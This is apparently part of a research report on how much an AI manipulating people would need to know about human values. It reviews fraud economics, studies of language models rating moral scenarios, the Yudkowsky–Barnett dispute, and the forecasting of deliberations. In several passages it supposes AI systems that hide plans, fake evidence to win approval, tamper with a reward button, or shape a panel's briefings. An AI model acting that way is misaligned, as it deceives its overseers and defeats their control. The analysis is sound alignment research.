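Fraudsters can also succeed without insight by trying the same thing on everybody. Suppose a con artist studies each target for a full day and persuades one in five. In a month of twenty working days, he finds four victims. A rival texts a million people that their parcel is waiting and they owe two pounds for delivery. If one recipient in ten thousand hands over their bank details, he has a hundred victims by the evening, without knowing which of them were expecting a parcel. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic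 explains why such messages are so common.

The parcel message relies on one motive most people have, the wish to get what they ordered. Other familiar scripts rely on the fear of losing one's savings, the hope of a windfall, obedience to someone who sounds official, or a grandparent's concern for a grandchild in trouble. A fraudster needs only a handful of these motives, and usually adds a deadline so that the victim has no time to ask anyone.

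Fraudsters can even let victims identify themselves. In 2012, Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, asked why so many scammers claim to be from Nigeria when the claim immediately makes most readers suspicious. He argued that the suspicion is useful to the scammer. Sending the first email takes almost no effort, but answering the replies takes hours, and those hours are wasted on anyone who becomes suspicious later. An absurd opening puts these people off before they reply. In the following invented example, every reply takes an hour to deal with.

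| First email | Replies | People who eventually pay | Hours of work per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 2,000 | 50 | 40 |
| Absurd | 100 | 40 | 2.5 |

The absurd email loses the scammer ten victims but saves him 1,900 hours. He would need to be an excellent judge of character to work out who is credulous by studying people one at a time, but he gets nearly the same result by sending an absurd email, without judging anyone.

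Some fraud scripts contain a great deal of knowledge about people, which the fraudster borrows. A person in a call centre can read out a story about a frozen bank account written by someone who understood how frightened people behave. But a script can also work without anyone having understood why. If a gang tries fifty openings and keeps the three that make the most money, those three will suit people's motives even if every member of the gang is a poor psychologist. Developers who train a system on success at persuasion apply the same kind of capability pressure.

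Scripts do badly when a particular person matters. If a fraud depends on the finance director of one company, the fraudster can't move on to someone else when she hangs up. He has to find out whom she trusts, how her chief executive writes and what would strike her as odd. A romance fraud that lasts for months also takes more than a script, because the victim asks questions, makes plans and tells her friends, who warn her. The fraudster can adjust to her responses, but he still needs to know a good deal more about her than the sender of the parcel message does. An AI whose plans depended on a few officials would also need to know a good deal about them, while one that only needed anyone who would run an errand could rely on a script.

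### How far the comparison goes

Psychopaths show that someone can know a fair amount about what others value without sharing those values. They are weaker evidence that manipulation requires such knowledge, or that a need to manipulate would produce it. As a psychopath grows up, parents and teachers tell him thousands of times what is cruel or unfair and why, so he might have learned this even if he had never tried to deceive anybody. A language model is in a somewhat similar position, since the human writing it is trained on contains the same explanations.

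A psychopath has a human brain. He gets hungry, enjoys comfort and dislikes pain, so his own reactions are a reasonable guide to what another man would do for money or to avoid a beating. He seems to judge other people's fear and distress less reliably. An AI with no feelings of this sort might make mistakes that no psychopath would make, or it might learn about fear from evidence and avoid the psychopath's mistake of assuming that others feel as little of it as he does.

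Psychopaths' failures are just as hard to apply to an AI. Suppose a psychopath cheats a business partner and is astonished when the partner's whole family turns against him. He may not understand loyalty, he may understand it well enough but not have thought about the family, or he may have thought about them and taken the money on impulse anyway. Only the first explanation involves a lack of knowledge. The work of Drayton and colleagues makes the second quite plausible, and Cleckley's portrait makes the third plausible too. A patient planner with ample computing power would have less reason to overlook the family and might not act on impulse at all, so it could do better than the psychopath with the same understanding of people.

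These tests also used ordinary people's present judgments as the standard, so they measure how well someone knows stated values. Psychopaths taking them never had to predict what anyone would value after long reflection.

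## Language models that predict moral judgments, and the dispute over GPT-4

Most studies of psychopaths asked participants for their own moral opinions, although a manipulator mainly needs to know other people's. Tests of language models usually measure knowledge of other people's stated values fairly directly, because a model only has to give the ratings that people give. It can do well without holding any moral opinions itself.

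### A correlation of 0.95

Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi, an early system for predicting moral judgments, in 2021 and described it in a journal in 2025. They trained it on moral judgments from large numbers of people recruited online. In their review of this research, *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) report that Delphi did substantially better than general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and could adjust its verdicts to subtle differences in context. It also picked up biases and cultural limitations from its training data. Its developers recommended combining such models with an explicit statement of moral theory that both people and machines could read.

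Dillion and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, which was not built to judge morality. They used 464 scenarios from earlier psychological studies, ranging from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone, and compared the model's ratings with people's. The correlation was 0.95, and it was similarly high across age groups and for both men and women. Some psychologists concluded that language models might stand in for human participants in certain studies.

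A correlation this high sounds like near-perfect knowledge of what people think, but a much cruder kind of knowledge can produce it. Suppose half of a set of scenarios are good deeds, with ratings that average 2.5, and the other half are bad deeds, with ratings that average −2.5. Within each half, the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8. A program that knows only which deeds are good and which are bad would give all the good ones the same high rating and all the bad ones the same low rating. Its correlation with people's ratings would be

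2.5 / √(2.5² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.95.

This program couldn't distinguish yelling at a waiter from breaking his arm. GPT-3.5 may well have captured more about moral judgments than this program did, but the correlation alone doesn't show that.

Dillion and colleagues (2025) later found that people rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning as slightly more moral, trustworthy and correct than that of ordinary Americans or an expert ethicist. This suggests that the model had learned what kind of moral arguments people like, as one would expect after training on human approval. But people may prefer an adviser's reasoning to their own even if the adviser could not have predicted what they would say.

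### Changing "shame" to "shave"

Schröder and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 had done well because the scenarios used wording common in its training data. They rewrote thirty of the scenarios so that each looked almost the same but meant something different, in one case by changing a single letter. People and several models then rated both versions. The table shows the average ratings for the first eight scenarios, where 4 is extremely moral and −4 is extremely immoral.

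| Original act | Changed to | People, before and after | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself | … before buying food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Stopping one's wife from leaving home or seeing others | … from leaving Earth or seeing aliens | −3.00 → −0.06 | −3.98 → −3.67 |
| Breaking a wounded combatant's hand to get information | Taking his hand to get information | −2.30 → −1.16 | −3.94 → −2.59 |
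| Housing nieces and nephews because one's sister is very unwell | … because she is too lenient | 3.40 → 1.90 | 3.89 → 3.77 |
| Closing the lift before an elderly neighbour can get in | … before an elderly mosquito can get in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Copying a classmate's answers in an exam | Copying a classmate's notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | … to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
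| Refusing a well-paid job with a weapons maker on principle | … with a maker of cancer treatments | 2.40 → 1.42 | 3.86 → 3.79 |

In these eight cases, people's ratings changed by 2.2 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.5. GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlated with people's at 0.99 for the original wordings and 0.43 for the new ones. Across all thirty scenarios, people's ratings of the original and new versions correlated at only 0.54, and the models agreed with people considerably less on the new versions. Even Centaur, the model trained on millions of choices from psychology experiments, departed noticeably from people's answers. Different models also gave very different answers to the new scenarios.

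GPT-4o-mini did respond to some of the changes, adjusting its ratings more than people did when the hand was no longer broken and when the exam answers became notes. Some of its other mistakes may come from odd questions. A reader who sees "to shave him" in a list of moral offences might reasonably take it for a misprint, and people's ratings of a man who keeps his wife from meeting aliens may not reveal much about their values.

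The mistake about debts is more serious. People really do pay creditors before feeding their children, and GPT-4o-mini approved of this slightly more than of the original act. People's ratings of it had a standard deviation of 2.34, so their average near zero reflects strong disagreement rather than shared indifference. The model's ratings varied by only 0.06. A debt collector who used them to predict how the public would react to his methods would expect near-unanimous approval and instead meet strong disagreement.

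Language models can also respond too strongly to things that matter less to people. Schröder and colleagues cite a study by Garcia and colleagues (2024) in which the framing of a scenario changed models' moral judgments more than people's. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that models had a stronger *omission bias* than people, meaning a tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. If a medicine would kill ten people and save a hundred, a forecaster who asked such a model how the public would feel about it might overestimate the opposition.

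So a model can match people's average ratings without tracking what the ratings depend on. A person who hears about the beard responds to whether anyone is humiliated. GPT-4o-mini may have responded mostly to a beard, an elder and a blade, which appeared together with humiliation in the original studies. Nobody could tell these two ways of judging apart using only the original scenarios. McDowell expected the same weakness in an outsider who learns a community's moral words without understanding its concerns.

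### How much these errors matter to a predictor

Schröder and colleagues think the problem is general. In their view, a model trained on text can be expected to handle new text that resembles its training text, but there is no reason to expect it to handle new text that is similar only in meaning. They also cite a proof by van Rooij and colleagues that no efficient method can use observations alone to find a model that responds as people do to every possible input.

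The proof is less of a problem for an instrumental predictor than for a psychologist. It covers every possible input, and the predictor can tolerate errors on cases that don't affect its goals, such as mosquitoes in lifts. The argument about meaning is a bigger problem, because a new plan is likely to create situations that are described in similar words to old ones but differ in what people care about. But that argument is a prediction about how training on text works, and training has changed. Schröder and colleagues themselves note that language models used to treat "good" and "bad" as near-synonyms and that larger models do this less.

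All of these results concern models that their developers have since replaced. They show how a predictor can fail while scoring well, but they provide little evidence of how often a model released in 2026 would fail. A current model might immediately recognize that it is wrong to pay a creditor before feeding a child. Researchers would have to test this with new rewordings, since the published ones may now be in the training data.

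Schröder and colleagues recommend checking a model's answers against real people's for every new use. A company planning an advertising campaign can easily do this. An AI hiding a plan could not ask people what they thought of it without revealing something about it, so it would have to rely on predictions in the kind of unfamiliar case where these models did worst.

### The Outcome Pump

By 2023, GPT-4 could usually give a sensible answer to a moral question. This started a long argument about whether writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had been wrong about how hard alignment would be. Much of the argument concerned a story Eliezer Yudkowsky told in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in 2007.

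A man in a wheelchair sees that his elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. He has an Outcome Pump, a device that keeps resetting time until an outcome he has specified occurs. It can't take instructions in English, so he shows it a photograph of his mother and sets it to favour outcomes in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body out of the building.

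The device works by changing the odds. If it resets time 99 percent of the time when a coin lands heads and 1 percent of the time when it lands tails, tails becomes 99 times as likely as heads. Now suppose that a firefighter has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying the mother 20 metres away, and that there is a one in a million chance of an explosion that throws her 60 metres. If the settings make the device a million times more likely to accept 60 metres than 20, the odds of the explosion against the rescue are

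(1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000) : 1/100 = 100 : 1.

These numbers are invented, but they show how a strong enough preference for distance can turn a freak accident into the expected result.

The man could add a rule against explosions, but then his mother might fall from a window and break her neck. He wants her not only alive but also unburned, not traumatized and still in touch with her family. He would give up the family dog to save her but would prefer not to. Yudkowsky points out that nobody has all these judgments written down in advance. People make them when they look at a possible outcome and see that they don't want it. If the man tried to list all his judgments, his wish would become an enormous table with an entry for every way events could go. The information needed to describe them is finite but large, and Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human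 morality."

In May 2024 he added a note because people were citing the story as proof that he had once expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He called this reading false. He wrote that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI and that the story is about how complex human values are. That complexity matters to AI because it determines how much one would have to get a machine to *want*, not what the machine could predict.

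The story supports him on this. The Outcome Pump has no information about mothers, so its failure can't show what a system with a great deal of it would do. The difficulty in the story is that the man has to express what he wants in terms the device can use.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, who started the 2023 dispute, thought GPT-4 had reduced this difficulty. He granted that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, and that GPT-4 might not care about human values at all. His claim was about a problem that falls between understanding human values and caring about them, which he called *value identification*: producing a function that takes a description of an outcome and returns a verdict on how good it is, close to the one an ordinary person would give.

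An AI could understand people's values without revealing them, but GPT-4 gives moral verdicts when asked. Barnett therefore argued that it had made human values *legible*, meaning that people could read its verdicts and use them. He thought GPT-4 was already close to an average person at telling good outcomes from bad ones, at least in text, and that later models would soon be as good. A developer could then use these verdicts as the reward for training another AI, as developers already do with reward models. Barnett gave this general strategy a better than even chance of working if others solved several further problems, including how to make an AI adopt the goal it is trained on.

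He expected critics to say that an ordinary person's judgment isn't good enough. He thought it was unreasonable to demand more, because the Outcome Pump story doesn't depend on any subtle point of ethics. Any ordinary person could have recognized that the man didn't want his mother blown up, and by 2023 a chatbot could too.

The problem in the story of the mother does seem much easier after GPT-4. If the man could connect the Outcome Pump to a language model that rejected every outcome he would find horrifying, the device would no longer choose the explosion or the fall from the window. He wouldn't have to write the enormous table himself, because the model could supply each entry when he needed it.

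The reworded scenarios show where "about as good as a person" needs qualifying. A function that wrongly rates closing a lift on a mosquito as bad would make an AI overcautious but do little harm, while one that rates paying creditors before feeding one's children as very good could do a lot of harm if an AI acted on it. People asking a chatbot for advice seldom encounter the second kind of error because they ask about ordinary situations. A machine that compares thousands of unusual plans would encounter it much more often.

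### Predicting a thumbs-up

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict whether a person would give something a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. He thought the hard part was shaping what a machine prefers. He compared GPT-4's grasp of values to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might well need ball bearings but is impossible to build for other reasons.

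One of his defenders appealed to the convergence argument, that reality corrects an AI's false beliefs but not its goals. A critic answered that developers can correct goals too, by filling half of the training data with examples of good and bad conduct. The defender responded that this rewards an AI for behaving well in training, whatever its reason. An AI that wanted to calculate digits of pi and believed that pleasing its developers would help would earn the same reward as one that wanted to please them.

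Barnett complained that this reply missed his point, since he had explicitly said he was not accusing anyone of expecting superintelligence to be bad at prediction. Another participant objected that everyone agreed about superintelligence and that the question was what machines would understand before they reached it. Yudkowsky accepted that he hadn't foreseen GPT-4, but maintained that the surprise was about the order in which abilities arrived, which he considers harder to forecast than which abilities AI will eventually have.

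Anyone who hopes to use a model's knowledge of human values to specify its goals needs the model to have that knowledge before it is too powerful to control. GPT-4 showed that a fairly weak system could know a good deal about what people approve of. But it learned this from human writing and ratings, so its success is poor evidence that a system that predicts people only as a means to another goal would have to work out what people value.

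Part of the disagreement was about what a goal's complexity implies. If a goal takes *N* bits to describe, a machine whose goals were set at random would have a one in 2ᴺ chance of getting it. For 100 bits, that is less than one in 10³⁰. Barnett's side argued that the description had become short, because a developer could now write "ask the language model what is good" and leave the details to the model. A critic replied that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks that having telephones solves alignment.

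Barnett's supporters answered this well by pointing out that a language model can judge a million plans in an afternoon, while a stranger on the telephone is slow and knows nothing about the decision. But the critic's comparison still shows that a short description isn't enough. Another participant argued more precisely that as a model learns more about the world, everything in its knowledge becomes easier to point to, including "what people value", "what people will approve of" and "whatever earns the reward". It matters which of these is easiest to point to, and greater knowledge doesn't necessarily favour the first.

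### Two meanings of "human values"

One reader who had read the whole discussion thought the two sides were using the same phrase for different things. Barnett and most of the commenters meant what this report calls stated values, which are what people say when asked about their values or what they would do in some situation. Yudkowsky and his colleagues meant idealized values, which are what people would arrive at through some ideal process of reflection.

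On this reading, GPT-4 can supply the first kind because anyone can. The second kind requires arguments and concepts that nobody has written down yet. The commenter thought that producing these was about as hard as inventing things in science and engineering without help, and far beyond GPT-4. The commenter also doubted that the second definition was coherent, but set that doubt aside.

The diagnosis fits Yudkowsky's 2008 claim that no set of examples labelled by people could fully mark out the boundaries of "good", because the future will contain cases nobody has imagined, and people would need real moral argument to settle them. The owner of the Outcome Pump knows that he doesn't want his mother to die, but he may have no opinion about whether a frozen head is a person, which is one of the questions Yudkowsky asks about how much of her the device should save. If he has none, a model that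 predicts what he would say today can only predict that he would hesitate.

The diagnosis doesn't cover the whole dispute, though. Nate Soares agreed that GPT-4 was nearly as good as ordinary people at answering moral questions, but he didn't think this made much difference. He thought the work of finding out which futures are worth having isn't contained in people's answers to dilemmas, however good the answers are. He also thought ordinary people couldn't directly name a goal that would stay good when a superintelligence pursued it with all its power, though sufficiently careful people might do it indirectly, by designing a process for finding one.

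Barnett asked Soares to name something that people could do and upcoming models couldn't. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect it to come up with the indirect methods that people have since proposed, such as having the machine work out what humanity would want after ideal reflection. He admitted that this was only loosely a test of the ability in question. It mostly tests whether a model can come up with an original philosophical idea, which most people who know what they value have never done.

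### Is present judgment enough for limited tasks?

Barnett accepted that Yudkowsky's most ambitious plan required idealized values. But Yudkowsky had advised starting instead with an AI that carries out a limited task, because curing cancer without killing patients or causing other disasters is simpler to describe than everything that is good. A page from about 2015 described the limited version as "insanely difficult" and the full version as "impossibly difficult". Barnett argued that GPT-4 was substantial progress on the limited version, because it generally does what people mean, not literally what they say, and can ask when an instruction is ambiguous.

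A hospital that wants an AI to design a cancer drug needs it to know that patients object to dying, to being experimented on without consent and to losing their savings, but not what humanity would think of cancer after a thousand years of philosophy. Doctors manage with the same kind of knowledge. Most of what an AI has to know for tasks like this seems to be what people would object to, including what they would object to if they knew more.

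It is less clear whether the reply extends to the tasks Yudkowsky had in mind, which were limited but would still change the course of history. Such a task would have consequences that people have never had to judge. A treatment that also stopped people from ageing would raise questions about work, inheritance and children on which today's opinions might be a poor guide. Most of what people ask of AI systems is far less consequential, and the person asking usually has only present judgment in mind.

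### The function is still a proxy

Several participants raised an objection that applies even to modest tasks. A model trained on human approval gives answers that people tend to approve of. A developer who uses those answers to measure what is good is relying on a *proxy*, something that usually goes along with the thing one cares about but isn't the same. Proxies tend to fail when someone tries hard to maximize them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Schools that raise test scores by drilling pupils on old papers are a common example.

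Good results on ordinary tests don't settle the matter. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 is harmful in a way that the function misses, and that each such plan scores higher than any good one. If researchers tested the function on 464 randomly chosen plans, there would be a 95 percent chance that none of them was harmful in this way, so the function could look perfect. But an AI that searches for the highest-scoring plan is more likely to find a harmful one the longer it searches.

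| Plans compared | Chance that the winner is harmful |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% |

One participant gave an example of such a plan for the man with the Outcome Pump. A capable AI aiming for his approval could tell him that his mother was safe and fake a phone call from her. If the AI gave the language model the same false story, the model would also approve, even if its knowledge of human values were faultless, because it would be judging an outcome that never happened.

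Yudkowsky made a related point when he and Barnett returned to the argument in 2024. He said a function can't be connected directly to an AI's goals because it has to exist somewhere as a physical thing. If it is a person pressing a button, an AI that experiments with the button will discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to press it.

Barnett thought that developers could prevent this, because judging a plan is usually easier than coming up with one, and people could use simpler AI tools to check the reports and watch for tampering. He expected the supervisor to remain in control almost all the time. Another participant considered the proxy objection the strongest one against Barnett, but conceded that a later, better-trained model might give verdicts good enough to train on. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how hard the AI searches and how well people can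 verify what it tells them, and the moral-rating studies measured neither.

Soares recalled that Yudkowsky had described a way for an AI to find out whether its reward depended on people's approval or on what they value. The AI could construct an outcome that looks wonderful to people but that they would reject if they understood it. If they rated it highly, the AI would know that its reward depended on their approval. To construct such an outcome deliberately, it would need to know both what people would approve of and what they value. An instrumental predictor that only needed people's cooperation could skip the experiment, because it would be seeking only their approval.

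## Forecasting what people conclude after deliberation

Some plans need approval that people give only after deliberation. A drug company needs a licence from a regulator, and a developer may need to win a planning inquiry. The people who decide hear evidence and argue before they reach a verdict, and they may change their minds. An instrumental predictor may therefore have to forecast what they will conclude.

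Predicting the verdict of an inquiry comes closer than any other task to requiring an AI to know people's idealized values, because an inquiry gives people more information and time to think. But its members get tired, face a deadline and see only the evidence the parties chose to present. The AI has to predict the verdict they will actually reach, including any mistakes in it.

### When a plan depends on a verdict

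In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether the country should resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Suppose a contractor had to decide beforehand whether to keep its workers. In this invented example, keeping them costs $10 million, and dismissing them costs $30 million in rehiring if construction resumes. If *p* is the probability that it resumes, dismissing them costs $30*p* million on average, so the contractor should keep them if *p* is above one third. Even a rough forecast can be useful here, because the contractor would keep its workers whether *p* was 60 percent or 90 percent.

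The AI might not need to forecast the panel's decision. It could pay the workers by the week while it watched the hearings, or sign a contract that paid it regardless of the verdict. If it could finish the reactors before the panel met, the verdict would come too late to matter.

It could also try to influence the panel by writing the briefing papers or choosing the experts. Influencing people takes some knowledge of how they will react, but trial and error can replace much of that knowledge, as it does for the companies that run feeds. Courts and inquiries have rules against such influence, and a party that breaks them may lose its case. Elections and long negotiations are more open to influence, since anyone can campaign and negotiators can change their offers.

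Forecasts of deliberation are therefore most useful to a system that can't control the deliberation or complete its plans before the deliberation ends. A much more powerful system might need these forecasts less, so we have less reason to infer from its power that it knows a lot about people's considered views. However, a powerful system may also have larger plans that depend on more institutions.

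### Quick judgments and slow ones

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to train programs for this task. Careful judgments are slow to collect, since a single one may take someone five hours of fact-checking. The researchers hoped that a program could learn mostly from quick judgments and still predict slow ones.

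More than 800 people made about 25,000 judgments on two tasks. In one, they estimated the probability that a statement such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg" was true, without looking anything up. They had 15 seconds to answer, then another 60 seconds to revise their estimate, and another 180 after that. In the other task, they judged claims by American politicians and journalists in stages of 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and could search the web.

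A program had to predict what probability a particular person would give at the last stage. Its error was the squared difference between the predicted and actual answers, averaged over all predictions. If someone ended on 90 percent and the program predicted 70 percent, the error for that prediction was 0.2², or 0.04. The researchers also repeated the test after deleting all but about 3 percent of the slow judgments from the training data.

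| Method | Estimates, all slow judgments | Estimates, few slow judgments | Political claims, all slow judgments | Political claims, few slow judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Neural network that learns about people and questions | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Trend in everyone's judgments of the same question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
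| Predict the right answer with certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Predict people's average answer to true or false statements | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

The method based on trends was among the best, although it ignored the wording of the question and who was answering it. It couldn't make predictions for a question that nobody had yet answered. The last two methods used the correct answers, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Predicting that people would confidently get everything right was worse than predicting 50 percent every time, because people were often wrong or unsure. So a forecaster who knew the correct answers would still need to know how often people reach them.

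Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were a poor test. People's slow judgments were too similar to their quick ones, and differences between people were hard to tell from noise. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the programs couldn't learn what made a question difficult, and the language models the researchers tried mostly memorized the training data. The questions in both tasks also had right answers, which a dispute about nuclear power or prisons may not have. The researchers had planned a third task, in which scientists would judge how useful papers were to their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

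The research organization Ought ran the study with Oxford researchers, and its project page, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, lists the app for collecting judgments as discontinued. Language models have since become far better at reading such questions, so reading them is largely no longer an obstacle, but slow judgments are still expensive to collect.

One alternative is to use slow judgments that people make anyway, such as court rulings, though these need careful comparison too. Some programs have predicted from the text of cases whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, with an average accuracy of 75 percent. Chen (2018), in *Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights discussion*, pointed out that always guessing "violation" would be right about 80 percent of the time. The comparison is fair only if the programs faced the same mix of cases, but it shows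 how a program's accuracy can sound impressive without beating a guess made without any knowledge of the judges.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, a more successful system, predicts what people will endorse during a deliberation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024) and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

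Groups of about five people in the UK considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many statements that the group might endorse, and a second, a *personalized reward model*, predicted how each member would rank them. The machine combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes and gave the group the top statements. Members ranked these and criticized the winner, and the machine used their criticisms to revise it.

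In 75 groups, participants preferred the machine's statements to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The mediators were other participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, not professionals. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. In other groups, participants preferred the revised statements to the first versions about two thirds of the time.

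Some participants also changed their opinions. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by the gap between the two sides, so a group split three to two scores 20 points and a group split four to one scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, roughly the effect of one person joining a three-to-two majority in every fifth group. It didn't rise among people who only read and rated each other's opinions. Participants reported no change of view in about 60 percent of discussions.

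The researchers then held an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit didn't change.

The machine's reward model predicted how people would rank statements a few minutes after explaining their views, so it had learned about their stated values. Developers had trained the machine to win endorsement, not to produce or predict these shifts in opinion. The researchers found no clear evidence that slanted statements caused the shifts, but their estimate was too uncertain to rule out a modest effect. Someone who needs a group to sign a joint statement could use such a system without knowing what the members would think a year later.

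### Simulating the citizens

A forecaster could instead ask a language model to play every member of a panel and simulate their debate. Researchers can check the simulated panel's conclusions against a *deliberative poll*, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s. Organizers survey a representative group, give them information and time to discuss it, and survey them again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the aim is to show what the public would think if it could consider an issue more deeply.

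Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried this with six language models and the Shin-Kori panel. For each model, they created 498 simulated citizens based on the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real survey respondents. The simulated citizens answered the question, read summaries of both sides' arguments, and debated in groups of six for three rounds. In a control condition, each citizen saw only its own earlier remarks. The table shows what percentage of those who chose a side favoured resuming construction.

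| | At the start | After information | After debate | After talking alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |
| The other four models | 29 to 51 | 34 to 41 | 31 to 49 | 28 to 48 |

The real panel favoured resuming construction throughout, but all six simulations ended with a majority for halting it. A forecaster who used only the first real survey and assumed that nobody would change their mind would have been 2.2 points out, compared with 10 points for the best simulated debate. However, this is a single poll, and assuming no change would do badly on a panel whose views shifted.

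The simulated citizens often changed position, but mostly not because of the discussion. They replied to each other and gave reasons for both sides, as if deliberating, yet they ended up with similar positions when they heard nobody else. Jang and colleagues also gave them an argument against their current position and varied its supposed source. Between 81 and 93 percent switched sides when the argument appeared as their own previous remark. In every model, fewer switched when it was attributed to another participant than when it had no source.

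The simulated citizens' opinions also differed from those of real people before deliberation. In a separate test, Jang and colleagues gave 640 invented Korean citizens eight questions from national surveys. All of GPT-6-sol's simulated citizens preferred more flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61 percent of real respondents. Differences in policy support between simulated demographic groups ran in the same direction as those between the real groups in only 49 of 110 comparisons.

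The models are recent, so old technology doesn't fully explain the failure. But the researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and the simulated debate was much less extensive than the real panel's three days with experts and moderators. Having a model play each citizen is also only one way to make a forecast. When the researchers asked directly, all six models answered correctly that the real panel had recommended resuming construction. That result was presumably in their training data, so their answers aren't evidence that they could have predicted it. A fairer test of direct forecasting would use panels that met after a model's training had ended.

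### Whether reflection settles moral views

A forecaster probably can't predict what people will conclude by adding a standard correction to their first opinions, because reflection doesn't seem to move people reliably in one direction. *DeliberationBench* cites research by Fishkin and colleagues in which average opinion often changed substantially, participants learned more about the issues, and polarized groups sometimes moved closer together on complex policies. In the Shin-Kori poll, however, average opinion hardly changed.

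Laboratory studies of moral reflection have also produced conflicting results. In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) had people solve puzzles with tempting wrong answers, to encourage reflection, before they judged moral dilemmas. These people became more willing to accept harm for a better overall result. But FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the study. In *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, Kara-Yakoubian (2025) reports on a newer study that asked people to think about the reasons for their choices. They became more sensitive to moral rules but no more sensitive to consequences.

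*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested whether reflection helps only people who are good at it. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They judged two versions of the runaway-train dilemma in random order. In one version, someone diverts the train. In the other, someone kills one person to stop it, either by pushing him into its path or by dropping him through a trapdoor.

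People who had just judged one of the more disturbing versions rated diverting the train 4.2 on average, on a scale where 7 is extremely bad, while people who judged diverting first rated it 3.2. Among people who saw the pushing version, 45 percent rated pushing and diverting the same if pushing came first, and 24 percent did if it came second. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. Among professors specializing in ethics, the share giving equal ratings was 26 percent in one order and 56 percent in the other, but there were only 99 of them, and the effect on them wasn't reliably larger than on other philosophers.

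Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long, but the order affected their answers just as much. The experiment shows that expertise and a stable prior opinion protect people less than one might expect. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* says that later studies have confirmed the finding. The experiment doesn't show that long reflection would fail too, because a minute or two of thought about a familiar puzzle is very different from weeks on a jury.

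The effect of case order on people's general principles is less certain. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that order also changed whether philosophers said that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. The 2015 study didn't reproduce this, so a forecaster might do better at predicting a philosopher's principles than her verdicts on cases.

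### Knowing the route as well as the person

A forecaster who knows everything about a juror's character may still not know which witness she will hear first, and details like this can affect what people conclude. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants to choose between two responses to a disaster, one that would certainly save some of the people at risk and one that might save all of them or nobody. Among philosophers, 79 percent chose the gamble when the options described how many would die, compared with 32 percent when the same options described how many would be saved.

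If each wording is equally likely, a forecaster who doesn't know which one a philosopher will read should always guess that she will gamble, and will be right 55.5 percent of the time. A forecaster who knows the wording, but nothing more about the philosopher, can guess "gamble" for the first wording and "play safe" for the second, and will be right 73.5 percent of the time.

A long deliberation has many more such details. Six witnesses can appear in 720 different orders, and each witness's testimony may prompt questions that change what the next one says. A forecaster would need to know the timetable, the briefing papers and who tends to speak first, or give a probability that averages over the possibilities. Whoever sets the agenda has an easier task. For example, someone writing a questionnaire can get more people to choose the safe option just by using the word "saved", without having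 to predict what people would choose under a fairer description.

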